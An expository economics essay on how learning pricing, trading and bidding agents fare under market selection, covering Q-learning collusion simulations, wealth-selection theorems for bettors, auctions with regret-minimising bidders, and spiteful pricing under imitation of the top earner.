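The best-known evidence on how long pricing agents need to learn is a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices against each other, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate.

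Each agent kept a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. A situation was the pair of prices from the period before. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations, and so 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of what the agent would earn, now and later, by charging that price in that situation. After every period the agent revised the one cell it had used:

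new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on the future. If α is 0.15, the cell holds 100 and the latest evidence is 120, the new value is 103. The agents charged random prices at first, then did so less and less often. Calvano and colleagues considered the learning finished once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

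They measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

which is 0 if the agents earn what they would at the Nash equilibrium and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. A gain of 80% in the two-seller market would mean a profit of 2,444 each, which the sellers earn if both charge about 42.5, compared with 33.3 at the equilibrium.

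The agents had also learned to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually return to the old price. Without memory of past prices they could not punish a cut, and the gain nearly vanished. The gain fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding prices to the nearest one allowed. With four sellers the gain was still 56%.

All this took an average of 850,000 periods at mid-range settings, and several million where the agents explored most. If a period is an hour, 850,000 periods take 97 years. They take 16 years if a period is ten minutes, which one report gave as the average time between price changes for Amazon products in 2018. Shorter periods would help only if customers responded quickly enough for the agent to see how a new price affected its profit.

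Calvano and colleagues argued that algorithms which grossly fail to optimise would probably be dismissed quickly. The same applies to slow learners. At the same settings, a Q-learning agent reviewed after three months of hourly pricing would still be choosing 98% of its prices at random, and a firm that retired it then would be doing so about 97 years too early. Frequent reviews therefore favour ways of learning that earn more early on, even if others might have earned more in the end. Similarly, in McAvoy and colleagues' model, the selfish learning rule won if players had few steps before the comparison.

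### Training in simulation

Later research mostly agrees that a firm could not afford to let such an agent learn in a live market. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), the agents always needed more than a million rounds and averaged over two million, and a firm might suffer significant losses for hundreds of thousands of periods before its profits rose above the Nash level. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that simulations let algorithms explore as much as they need, which would be expensive outside a simulation.

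An alternative to learning on the job is to train the agent in simulation before deploying it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) did this in an experiment where people could hand their pricing to software. It trained a Q-learning agent against itself, froze the resulting strategy and gave every participant the same one. It justifies this approach by arguing that self-play produces strategies that work well against many kinds of opponent.

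There is a fair amount of evidence that agents that have learned to keep prices high do not reliably continue to do so when they meet new partners or enter the market. Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and let them continue learning without random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. But the recovery still took tens of thousands of periods at live prices, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) points out, and the firms would have lost profit in the meantime. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion broke down when trained agents moved from the training environment to the market.

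*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), a preregistered randomised experiment, found that agents learn to set higher prices when they keep the same partner. It also found a difference when trained agents faced an agent they had not trained with, but this test could not separate adaptation to one partner from the general difficulty of facing a new one.

This is a problem for heredity, because a perfect copy of a pricing agent may earn far less than the original when it faces a different rival. A shop that copied one of Calvano's agents because of its 85% gain would have started with a gain of only 20%.

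### Faster learners and lower prices

Better algorithms have shortened the learning time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, agents that used neural networks instead of a table settled on high prices within about 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour, because each result also taught them something about nearby prices. The paper compares this with German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour. Margins there took a couple of years, or about 17,500 periods, to rise after neighbouring stations adopted pricing software. If those algorithms did learn to charge more, they presumably didn't start from nothing.

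The information an agent learns from can matter more than how quickly it learns. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) gives the example of a firm that charges $7 while its rival charges $8. An agent that learns only from its own results finds out what $7 earned. A more informed agent also works out what it would have earned at other prices, such as $6. In the paper's simulations, two sellers had a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10, and their agents maximized only current profit. The informed agents soon came down to a price just above cost, and the others settled far higher. Random experimentation did little to lower the higher prices, but telling the agents that customers buy less when the price goes up worked much better.

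*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* casts more doubt on collusion. It studies bandit algorithms, which learn only the profit at the price they charged, and most of them converged to Nash prices. The exception was upper confidence bound, which favours prices that could plausibly turn out well. It kept prices high only when a few sellers all ran the same version of it. When sellers used different algorithms, prices soon fell to the Nash level. A dominant vendor could therefore raise prices unintentionally by removing the variation among sellers' algorithms.

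Researchers also disagree about whether the high prices in these simulations are collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between genuine collusion, where the threat of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, and spurious collusion, where the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that Q-learning agents without memory should end up at Nash prices if they explore long enough, although the time needed grows extremely fast as the agents put more weight on the future. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, complained that the simulated markets were too simple to present the problems that machine learning practitioners face in real ones.

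The distinction matters for selection because a firm could earn more by cutting a spurious high price, so an agent that found this gain should spread. But the gain may be very small. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested. In the rest, cutting the price typically gained a few hundredths of a percent. If the gain is 0.05% and a store's weekly profit varies by 10%, the noise level used earlier, a firm would need more than 600,000 store-weeks per agent to detect it. So a market could keep a spurious high price for as long as it would keep a genuine one.

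### Growth, copying and the time they take

Suppose firms that use a certain routine grow by 12% a year and all other firms by 10%. Each year the ratio of the first group's sales to the second group's is multiplied by 1.12/1.10. If the routine starts with 1% of the market, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 1 before the routine has half, which takes

ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 255 years.

Even if the firms with the routine grew by 20% a year, it would take 53 years.

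Copying is much faster. Let x be the share of firms with the better routine, and suppose that each week a quarter of all firms look at another firm at random and copy its routine if it is better. Then

x′ = x + 0.25 x(1 − x),

and the routine goes from 1% to 50% in 20 weeks. This assumes that a firm recognises the better routine when it sees it. If the better routine earns only 2% more, and firms simply copy whoever made more profit last week, they will pick the better one of the two about 56% of the time. Many firms will then switch the wrong way, and the routine will need a little over three years.

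| How the routine spreads | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| Firms with it close at 9.5% a year, others at 10% | About 830 years |
| Firms with it grow at 12% a year, others at 10% | About 255 years |
| Weekly copying, judged on one week's profit | About 3 years |
| Weekly copying by firms that recognise the better routine | 20 weeks |
| An update from a vendor that supplies half the market | One night |

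In the slow processes, the routine also has to survive every update to the agent, and a vendor that retrains its agent every quarter will do so about 1,000 times in 255 years. If each update had a 1% chance of wiping out the routine, about 4% of the firms using it would lose it every year. The sales it governs would then grow by only 7.6% a year, compared with 10% for everyone else, so the routine would become rarer even though it helped every firm that had it.

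Growth and bankruptcy can therefore select only for things that change more slowly than the agents do. A particular set of weights is unlikely to last long enough, but a firm's habit of retraining on profit instead of revenue might persist for decades.

### What the market selects when agents are frozen

A frozen agent can still react to its rivals. A finished Q-table sets the agent's price after every pair of prices, so the agent may respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own. But it will always respond the same way to the same prices, however badly that works out. An LLM agent with fixed weights is a less clear case, because it can adapt to the prices in its prompt. A firm can copy this ability by using the same model version, prompt and price history.

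If a frozen agent follows fixed rules, firms can choose only among behaviours between updates, such as charging 33.3 or matching a price cut. The agent's way of learning lies in its training process, meaning the data and reward that the firm or vendor uses and how often it retrains the agent.

A rival that copies the frozen agent does not get that process. Suppose a shop in the two-seller market copies an agent fixed at the equilibrium price of 33.3, and demand then rises so that 130 replaces 100 in both equations. If the other seller keeps adjusting, its price settles at 40.8, and the shop with the copy earns 3,472 a round. If the shop had also been retraining its agent on current sales, both prices would have settled at 43.3, and the shop would have earned 3,756.

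A firm would need to see several successive versions to judge a vendor's update process. If a vendor retrains every quarter, eight updates take two years, and the firm may well have changed vendors by then. At Composer's fastest pace, eight updates take 40 hours. A customer of a slow vendor therefore mostly chooses a single version, and keeps or drops the vendor's update process according to how good that version happens to be.

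## Which bidding and trading agents gain money, and which lose it?

A trading agent can gain or lose influence without anyone copying or replacing it, because it can stake its winnings from one trade on the next. Economists have proved several theorems about who ends up with the money in such markets. These theorems are the closest economics comes to proving that markets select among learners.

Suppose two agents bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each stakes its whole balance every time, split between heads and tails according to its beliefs. One believes the chance of heads is 60%, and the other believes it is 50%. Both start with 50, so the first puts 30 on heads and 20 on tails, and the second puts 25 on each. The agents share the pot of 100 in proportion to their stakes on the side that came up. If the coin lands heads, the first agent gets 100 × 30/55 = 54.5,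 and if it lands tails, it gets 100 × 20/45 = 44.4.

Heads therefore multiplies the ratio of the first agent's balance to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per bet. To hold 99% of the money, the first agent needs a ratio of 99, whose logarithm is about 4.6, and that takes about 228 bets. Luck can delay it. After 228 bets the second agent is still ahead about 6% of the time, and the first needs about 640 bets to have a 95% chance of holding 99%.

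Making 228 bets takes less than four minutes at one a second, but more than four years at one a week, and by then people would probably have copied the better agent. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, similarly expect people to learn from one another faster than they trade in a slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, but more slowly than they trade in developed financial markets. Their theorems cover only changes in traders' wealth, not copying.

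### The market as a learner

In the first round, a claim that pays 1 if the coin lands heads costs 0.55. This is the average of the agents' beliefs, weighted by their money, and it moves towards 0.60 as the accurate agent gets richer. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, point out that the market's arithmetic is the same as a Bayesian's. A Bayesian gives each possible theory a starting probability, called a *prior*, and revises it according to how well the theory predicts what happens. The agents' shares of the money correspond to these probabilities. In the long run, the price is only as accurate as the best-informed agent's belief.

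The arithmetic also matches the replicator equation. After heads, the first agent's new share is its old share times 0.6/0.55, which is its own return divided by the average return. Norman shows that consumption shares also follow replicator dynamics in a wider economy, given logarithmic utility and a condition on beliefs.

If no agent's belief is right, the money goes to the agent whose belief is least wrong. Two agents can also be equally wrong in opposite directions. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, believing the chance is 50% reduces an agent's growth as much as believing it is about 69.5%. If those are the only two agents, the money swings between them forever, and each repeatedly holds nearly all of it. At any given moment, one agent would often be far ahead, but only because of luck.

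### The theorems and their conditions

In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that if all traders save according to the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually hold all the wealth in the market. In the coin market, this means splitting the balance according to the true odds, which gamblers call the Kelly rule. If nobody follows the Kelly rule, the most accurate traders need not become the richest.

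The rule differs from maximising expected wealth. Suppose 1,000 small agents each bet on a separate 60% coin, at a fixed price of 0.55 for heads. An agent that puts everything on heads earns 9% a bet on average, and one that splits its balance 60/40 between heads and tails earns only 1%. But the agent that bets everything on heads loses all its money the first time the coin lands tails. If all 1,000 agents bet this way, about six still have any money after ten bets, each with about 395 times what it started with. A firm that copied the top earners at that point would copy agents that are almost certain to go broke.

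Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. If they are equally patient, those who predict accurately still become the richest and drive the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a more general result, which for traders who differ only in their beliefs requires three conditions:

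- **Complete markets.** Traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome that pays only if that outcome happens.
- **Equal patience.** Traders discount future consumption at the same rate.
- **Bounded total wealth.** The economy's total resources stay between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling.

Under these conditions, cautious and bold traders with the same beliefs have the same prospects, as long as neither would risk ending up with nothing.

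### What breaks the result

Differences in patience can outweigh differences in accuracy. *The Market Organism* gives each trader a survival index,

s = ln β − I,

where β measures patience and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Traders whose index is below the highest one vanish. In the coin market, I is 0 for the accurate agent and 0.020 for the other. With logarithmic utility, β is also the fraction of its wealth that a trader reinvests, so for software it corresponds to the share of the balance that the owner leaves in the account. Suppose the accurate agent's owner withdraws 5% after every bet and the other owner withdraws 2%. The less accurate agent now has the higher index, and it typically holds 99% of the money after about 420 bets. The price drifts to 50%, although the coin still lands heads 60% of the time.

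Owners can also ruin a good firm by taking out too much money. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually. These firms pay out everything above a certain level, and a long enough run of losses uses up the rest.

Fresh funds have the opposite effect. An owner could cancel the less accurate agent's disadvantage by adding just over 2% to its balance after every bet. Friedman acknowledged that outside money could keep a failing business going. If a firm gives its advertising agent a fixed monthly budget, the agent's past winnings don't affect how much it can bid, and its survival depends on the metrics the firm uses to judge it.

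Incomplete markets can reverse the result. In an example from the survey by Blume and Easley, two traders buy the only available asset from a third. One correctly expects it to return 2 for every 1 invested, and the other expects 3. The optimist saves more because of the higher expected return, and the accurate trader can't buy a claim that would pay out when the optimist is wrong. After ten periods, the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth has fallen from a half to under 2%. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example, but product markets commonly lack such claims too. A retailer whose agent forecasts demand better than a rival's can stock the right number of headphones, but it usually can't bet against the rival's forecast.

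If total wealth grows without limit, attitudes to risk begin to matter, and a trader with worse beliefs can end up with nearly all the wealth. Massari finds cases with infinitely many traders in which the market selects against those with correct beliefs, although prices still come to reflect accurate beliefs.

### Learners against learners

The agents so far had fixed beliefs. Computer scientists compare learning rules by their *regret*, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, the best fixed split was 60/40, and an agent that always bet 50/50 has a regret of about 2.0 in natural logarithms. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero.

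Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos prove in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) that after every bet, the logarithm of two agents' wealth ratio equals the difference between their regrets plus a term for their starting wealth. An agent therefore survives only if its regret does not exceed any competitor's by an amount that grows without limit. Shrinking regret per round does not guarantee this.

To see why, we can add an agent that starts with no view about the coin. After h heads in n tosses, it bets (h + 1)/(n + 2) of its balance on heads. A Bayesian who starts out thinking every probability of heads is equally likely would bet the same way, and so would one version of a standard no-regret algorithm. The table shows the typical share of the money that each of three agents holds after playing separately against a rival that knows the coin's probability of heads.

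| Agent | After 100 bets | After 10,000 bets | After 1,000,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believes 50% | 12% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Always believes 59% | 49% | 11% | Almost nothing |
| Learns from no starting view | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |

The learner finds the right odds but never earns back the money it loses on early mistakes. Its share falls towards zero very slowly. The agent frozen at 59% typically stays ahead of the learner for about 20,000 bets, or more than two years at one bet an hour. A firm that replaced its agents every quarter would usually see the frozen agent win.

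Easley and colleagues show that how long a slightly wrong agent lasts against an accurate one is inversely proportional to the square of its error. If the true probability is 60%, an agent that believes 50% falls to 1% of the money after 228 bets, while one that believes 59% takes about 22,000.

A Bayesian can drive out a learner like the one in the table without knowing the answer in advance, provided it chooses among a finite list of possibilities that includes the truth. Its expected regret then stays below a constant. Blume and Easley had already found that among Bayesians who consider whole ranges of possibilities, the market favours those who estimate fewer numbers. Suppose two agents bet on a loaded die. One knows that the loading affects only how often a six comes up, so it estimates one number. The other estimates a separate chance for each face, which takes five numbers. Both eventually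 find the right odds, but the ratio of the first agent's money to the second's roughly quadruples each time the number of throws doubles.

A Bayesian that considers only a few possibilities can lose money if none of them is true. For example, if a coin is fair but the Bayesian considers only 40% and 60% chances of heads, it will never settle on 50%, and any no-regret learner will eventually take its money. Small random errors in how much weight the Bayesian gives to new data can also stop it from ever settling, even if the errors average out to zero.

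Confidence is also a problem when the world changes. After the same Bayesian watches a 60% coin for 1,000 tosses, it will typically put the odds against 40% at more than 10³⁵ to one. If the coin then switches to 40%, the Bayesian needs about another 1,000 tosses before it considers 60% and 40% equally likely. If a rival knows about the switch and has the same amount of money as the Bayesian when it happens, the rival will typically have about 3,300 times as much after the next 100 tosses.

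Easley and colleagues propose adding a small amount to the probability of every possibility on the Bayesian's list after each update. This amount shrinks over time, to one in a million after 1,000 tosses. With this simple fix, the Bayesian would need about 170 tosses to recover instead of 1,000. They also suggest running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian falls too far behind. Both fixes keep the Bayesian's advantage when its list is right and nothing changes, so an agent with either one could survive in a wider range of markets.

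### Auctions between learning bidders

In these models, traders ignore their own effect on prices. In an auction for a single advertising slot, one rival's bid can set the price. The advertiser also sets its agent's goal by telling it how much a click is worth.

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding without an agent should bid what the slot is worth to them, because the bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. But Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan have shown that advertisers who bid through regret-minimising agents can gain by misreporting their values to those agents.

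The reason is that a losing agent learns very little. If its rival always bids more, every bid it makes earns zero, so it has no reason to prefer a bid of 7 to a bid of 1. Bichler and colleagues note that the average play of no-regret algorithms is guaranteed to approach only a broad class of outcomes. These can include choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, such as bidding 1 for a click worth 8.

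Suppose a click is worth 10 to advertiser A and 8 to advertiser B, and the losing agent's bids end up spread evenly between zero and the value its owner reported to it. The winner then pays half that reported value on average.

| A tells its agent | B tells its agent | Winner | Average price | A's profit per click | B's profit per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | A | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | B | 5 | 0 | 3 |
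| 14 | 12 | A | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | B | 5 | 0 | 3 |

B gets nothing if it reports its true value, but it can win the slot at a profit by exaggerating. A can exaggerate in return, as in the third row. But if B claims 20, A gains nothing by winning the slot back, because it would pay an average of 10 a click, which is all a click is worth to A, so the slot goes to B even though B values it less.

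The trick fails in a *first-price auction*, where the winner pays its own bid. The winning agent tries to bid only slightly more than its rival, so the losing agent can sometimes win by raising its bid, and it has a reason to keep raising it up to the value its owner gave it. If B claims 12, its agent ends up paying about 10 for clicks worth 8. So an auction house that changed its rules could change which instructions spread among advertisers, even if nobody changed their bidding software.

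Both advertisers in the table could be renting the same software from the same vendor. Their agents would then learn in the same way and differ only in their instructions. If B's success led it to expand or others to copy it, exaggerated values would become more common, but the way agents learn would not change.

Owners also affect results in the betting market, where a better learner has an advantage only if they leave similar shares of the balance in the account and give their agents similarly good lists of possibilities to start from. In the earlier example, a difference of three percentage points in withdrawals reversed the result. To find out which of two agents learns better, a vendor would therefore have to run them in similar auctions with the same starting information, budget and declared value, rather than just compare its clients' profits.

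## Does copying the most profitable pricing agent produce spite?

In the two-seller market, both sellers earn 2,222 at the Nash price of 33.3. If one cuts its price to 25, its own profit falls to 2,083, but its rival's falls to 1,944. This is an example of *spite*, in which a seller reduces its own profit but reduces its rival's by more. A firm that copies the most profitable seller would now copy the one that cut its price.

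Around 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton described spiteful acts, in which an animal harms both itself and another, and showed that selection could favour them if the population was not very large. In a large population, hurting one neighbour hardly changes the average the animal has to beat. Schaffer applied the same reasoning to firms.

### The price that always ranks first

The usual definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes a large population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to small ones, where the newcomer and the incumbent may face only each other. For two sellers, a price p\* is stable if, for every other price p,

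π(p\* | p) ≥ π(p | p\*),

where π(a | b) is again the payoff of a against b. The left-hand side is what the incumbent earns once the newcomer has arrived, and the right-hand side is what the newcomer earns.

A price passes this test if no other price gives a seller a higher *relative payoff* against it. An agent's relative payoff is its profit minus the average profit of its rivals. In the two-seller market, seller 1's relative payoff is

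p₁(100 − 2p₁ + p₂) − p₂(100 − 2p₂ + p₁) = (100p₁ − 2p₁²) − (100p₂ − 2p₂²).

Both profits contain the same p₁p₂ term, which cancels when one profit is subtracted from the other. What remains of each seller's profit depends only on its own price and peaks at 25, so the seller whose price is closer to 25 always earns more.

If both sellers charge 25, each earns 1,875. If one raises its price to 33.3, it earns 1,944, while its rival, still at 25, earns 2,083. A seller that compares its profit with what it earned before will keep the new price, but one that compares its profit with its rival's will go back to 25.

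Spite can also be an agent's goal. Suppose firms choose between an agent that maximises profit and one that maximises relative payoff. In this market the relative-payoff agent always charges 25, and the most profitable reply to 25 is 31.25.

| Agent's goal | Rival's goal | Agent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Relative payoff | Profit | 2,031 | 1,953 |
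| Relative payoff | Relative payoff | 1,875 | 1,875 |

As with the fast and slow agents, foresight and copying lead to different choices. A firm with foresight would choose the profit-maximising agent, which earns more than the spiteful one against either rival (2,222 instead of 2,031 against a profit-maximising rival, and 1,953 instead of 1,875 against a spiteful one). But when the two kinds meet, the spiteful agent earns 2,031 and the profit-maximising agent 1,953, so firms that copy the higher earner in their own market will both end up with spiteful agents.

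The effect fades as the number of sellers grows. Suppose each seller's sales are 100 minus twice its own price plus the average price of the others. The Nash price is then 33.3 for any number of sellers, but the stable price for n sellers is

p\* = 100 / (3 + 1/(n − 1)).

This gives 25 for two sellers, 28.6 for three, 30.8 for five and 32.3 for eleven. A price cut does the same total damage in each case, but with more rivals, each one suffers less of it.

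The result does not depend on copying either. In Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen's model, firms do not copy each other, yet the strategies that prevail are also stable in Schaffer's sense. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen prove that when one firm's activity benefits the others, selection typically leads to even less of it than at the Nash equilibrium, and when it harms the others, to even more. A high price benefits competing sellers, so selection pushes prices below the Nash level.

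### Why firms that copy end up selling at cost

The best-known version of the result is about firms that choose how much to produce. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) models several firms that make an identical product and sell it at a single market price, which falls as total output rises. Each firm copies the output of whichever firm earned the most in the last period, a rule economists call *imitate-the-best*, and occasionally tries a random output instead. In the long run, the firms produce so much that the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. Economists call this the Walrasian outcome and normally expect it only in markets with a great many firms.

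*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) gives the proof for firms with the same constant cost per unit. Because they all sell at the same price, they make the same profit on each unit and differ only in how many they sell.

1. If the price is above cost, the firm with the largest output earns the most, so the others copy it and total output rises.
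2. If the price is below cost, the firm with the smallest output loses the least, so the others copy it and total output falls.
3. If all firms produce the Walrasian output and one tries producing more, the price drops below cost and that firm loses the most. If it tries producing less, the price rises above cost and that firm gains the least. Nobody copies it in either case, and it goes back.
4. One experiment in the right direction is therefore enough to move the market towards the Walrasian output, but leaving it takes at least two experiments in the same period.

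The last step makes the outcome permanent. If each of three firms experiments in 1% of periods, exactly one experiments about once every 34 periods, and exactly two experiment together about once every 3,400. This difference grows as experiments become rarer, and in the limit the market spends nearly all its time at the Walrasian output.

In Apesteguia and colleagues' laboratory market, three firms have no costs, and the price is 120 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 30 and earns 900. If one firm raises its output to 35, it earns 875 and the others earn 750. The others then copy it because it is the most profitable, and all three earn 525. If they later reach 40 in the same way, the price falls to zero. A firm that then cuts back to 35 earns 175, but the others earn 200, so it copies them and returns to 40, where all three earn nothing.

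When firms maximise profit, the equilibrium price can depend heavily on whether they choose prices or quantities. In the two-seller market, the Nash equilibrium price is 33.3 if the sellers choose prices and 40 if they choose quantities. Tanaka's *Irrelevance choice strategic variables in duopoly under relative profit maximization* shows that this difference disappears for two firms that maximise relative profit, at least when demand is linear and their costs are the same. In the two-seller market, such firms charge 25 either way.

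### Markets where copying leads elsewhere

The proof requires firms to have the same costs. Suppose that one seller in the two-seller market saves 100 a round with a cheaper warehouse. Both charge 25, and the seller with the cheaper warehouse tries 30. It earns 2,050 including the saving, and its rival earns 2,000. The rival copies the price of 30 because the first seller earned more, although the difference came from the warehouse. If the first seller had tried 20, it would also have earned more than its rival, which would have copied that price.

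Prices can therefore drift up or down. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that if one firm has even a slight advantage in fixed costs, and the possible outputs are close enough together, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount will occur some of the time in the long run. They also simulated 60 periods of their three-firm market with a modest advantage for one firm. When firms experimented 10% or 20% of the time, industry profits, excluding the advantage itself, were more than 35% higher than with equal costs.

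When products are complementary, meaning people use them together, spite pushes prices above the Nash price instead of below it. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended Vega-Redondo's result to a class of games that includes price competition between sellers of such products. Suppose one firm sells cameras and another sells lenses, and each sells 100 units minus twice its own price minus the other's price. The Nash price is 20, and each firm earns 800. If one firm raises its price to 25, it earns 750 and the other earns 700. Copying the higher earner again leads to a price of 25, which leaves both firms and their customers worse off than at the Nash price.

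If sellers offer identical products and customers buy the cheapest, copying need not lead prices away from the Nash equilibrium. Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, studied such a market with rising unit costs, where a range of prices can be Nash equilibria. In this market, copying the best performer's price always raised the copier's own profit, so every stable price was also a Nash price. She describes this agreement between stability and Nash equilibrium as an exception.

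Imitate-the-best also uses results from only one period, and a longer record can change what firms copy. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market have charged 50 for 100 rounds, and they now copy the price with the highest average profit in their joint records. One of them tries 37.5 and earns 2,812, so both charge 37.5 in the next round and earn 2,344 each. After two rounds with both sellers at 37.5, the average profit for that price has fallen to 2,438, while the average for 50 is still 2,497, so both go back to 50. Under imitate-the-best, they would never have returned to 50.

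### Students as sellers

Experimenters have tested these predictions on students, mostly in markets where players choose quantities. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, people in two early studies settled at the Nash equilibrium when they had just enough information to work out a best reply. When they could also see what their rivals chose and earned, they competed harder and earned less.

Apesteguia and colleagues put 45 students into groups of three for 60 periods. The students didn't know how profits depended on their choices, but after each period they saw what everyone in the group had chosen and earned. In some groups one player received a secret bonus of 50 points a period, equivalent to lower fixed costs. The theory predicts that the bonus will stop the drift to the Walrasian output, but the bonus made no significant difference. In both kinds of group the most common choice was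 the Walrasian output, and profits averaged about 40% below the Nash level, not counting the bonus.

A possible explanation is that the students were trying to beat one another. A fixed bonus changes who ranks first but not which output gives a player the largest lead, so a player who maximises relative payoff behaves the same with or without it. A player who copies the top earner can be misled by the bonus. Apesteguia and colleagues say that it would take more experiments to tell these two kinds of player apart.

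Other students were much less willing to copy. In *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend had 126 students in Barcelona play for 22 periods in groups of two or three. In the harder versions, the students had one minute to decide, received the market information in an awkward format, and saw the last period's most profitable output inside a border of asterisks. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend expected more copying in these versions but didn't find it. The students' choices changed mainly because they found the best reply less often. In most versions of this experiment, unlike the other one, players had full information about demand and costs, even if it was hard to use. A firm that knows its costs and has some idea of demand is in a similar position.

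Bosch-Domènech and Vriend also ran a session with pairs in which they paid only the higher earner each period. In the last two periods, every player chose the Walrasian output. People paid for rank therefore didn't need to discover spite by copying.

All these experiments were short, and a longer one had a different result. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had groups of two and three play 1,200 periods of four seconds each. As before, players could see everyone's outputs and profits but didn't know the profit formula. Output rose to highly competitive levels in the first 50 periods, then fell to about the Nash level after around 100 periods. It kept falling until pairs were close to the output that maximised their joint profit. Groups of three also went well below the Nash output on average.

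For a pair, the three benchmarks were 10 points a period at the Walrasian output, 40 at the Nash output and 69 at the joint maximum, so players could gain a lot by giving up imitation. Friedman and colleagues found that they replaced it with two habits. They matched the other players' output, and they continued in the same direction after a change that raised profit and reversed after one that lowered it. If all firms cut output together, the price and each firm's profit rise, so each cuts further. If one firm breaks away, the others match it, which removes most of its gain, and they also match it when it returns.

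At one price change an hour, 50 periods last about two days and 1,200 last 50 days. An agent that could change its own learning rule might stop acting spitefully within that time, but one with a fixed rule of copying the top earner would not, although the staff watching it might replace it. The students also saw exact profits, without the week-to-week noise that makes it hard for a shop to tell whether its last change helped.

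The number of players may matter too. *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot* (2024) predicted how output would depend on the feedback players received. New experiments showed the predicted effect with three and four players but not with two, although the formula for n sellers implies that spite should be strongest with two.

### When rules compete with rules

So far, firms have copied prices or outputs. If they copy whole rules for reacting to a rival, the result depends even more on which firms they compare. Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002), in *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, generated 19,702 rules for a market with two firms, each of which set a firm's output according to its rival's last output. Every rule played against every other rule and against itself. With the price equal to 1 minus total output and no costs, the winner was

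output = 0.49 − 0.414 × rival's last output.

The rule of playing the best reply to a rival's last output, 0.5 − 0.5 × that output, earned over 98% as much as the winner. A rule that led to Walrasian output when it played against itself earned less than a tenth as much. Dixon and colleagues think the near profit-maximisers did well because they always came close to a best reply, however strange the opponent.

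Dixon and colleagues judged a rule by its average profit over all its games, so a rule gained nothing by hurting its current opponent. This is the main difference from Vega-Redondo's model, where firms copy their direct rivals. In a second stage, rules that earned more than average became more common. A rule that came close to copying the rival's last output then took over, although it had done poorly in the tournament. It earns the highest joint profit when it plays against itself, and it had earned little in the tournament mainly because it copied opponents with bad rules, which were now dying out. When Dixon and colleagues added enough random replacement to keep many different rules in play, the population moved back towards rules that nearly maximise profit.

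*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies imitate-the-best, a rule that copies the top earner. The motivation was an experiment in which people played a quantity-setting market against computers with various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every computer except the one that used imitate-the-best.

Duersch and colleagues then asked how far ahead an opponent could get if it knew what the imitator would do and had unlimited time. In rock-paper-scissors, it could win every round, because the imitator always copies the move that won the last round and the opponent can play the move that beats it. They prove that in a symmetric two-player game with finitely many choices, an opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the relative payoffs contain a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

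The two-seller market has no such cycle, because the seller whose price is closer to 25 always earns more. If the imitator starts at 50, the opponent can charge 25 and earn 2,500 to the imitator's 1,250. The imitator then copies 25, and the opponent can never out-earn it again. The opponent's total lead is at most 1,250, no matter how many rounds they play. If the opponent lowers its price in smaller steps, the smaller leads add up to the same total.

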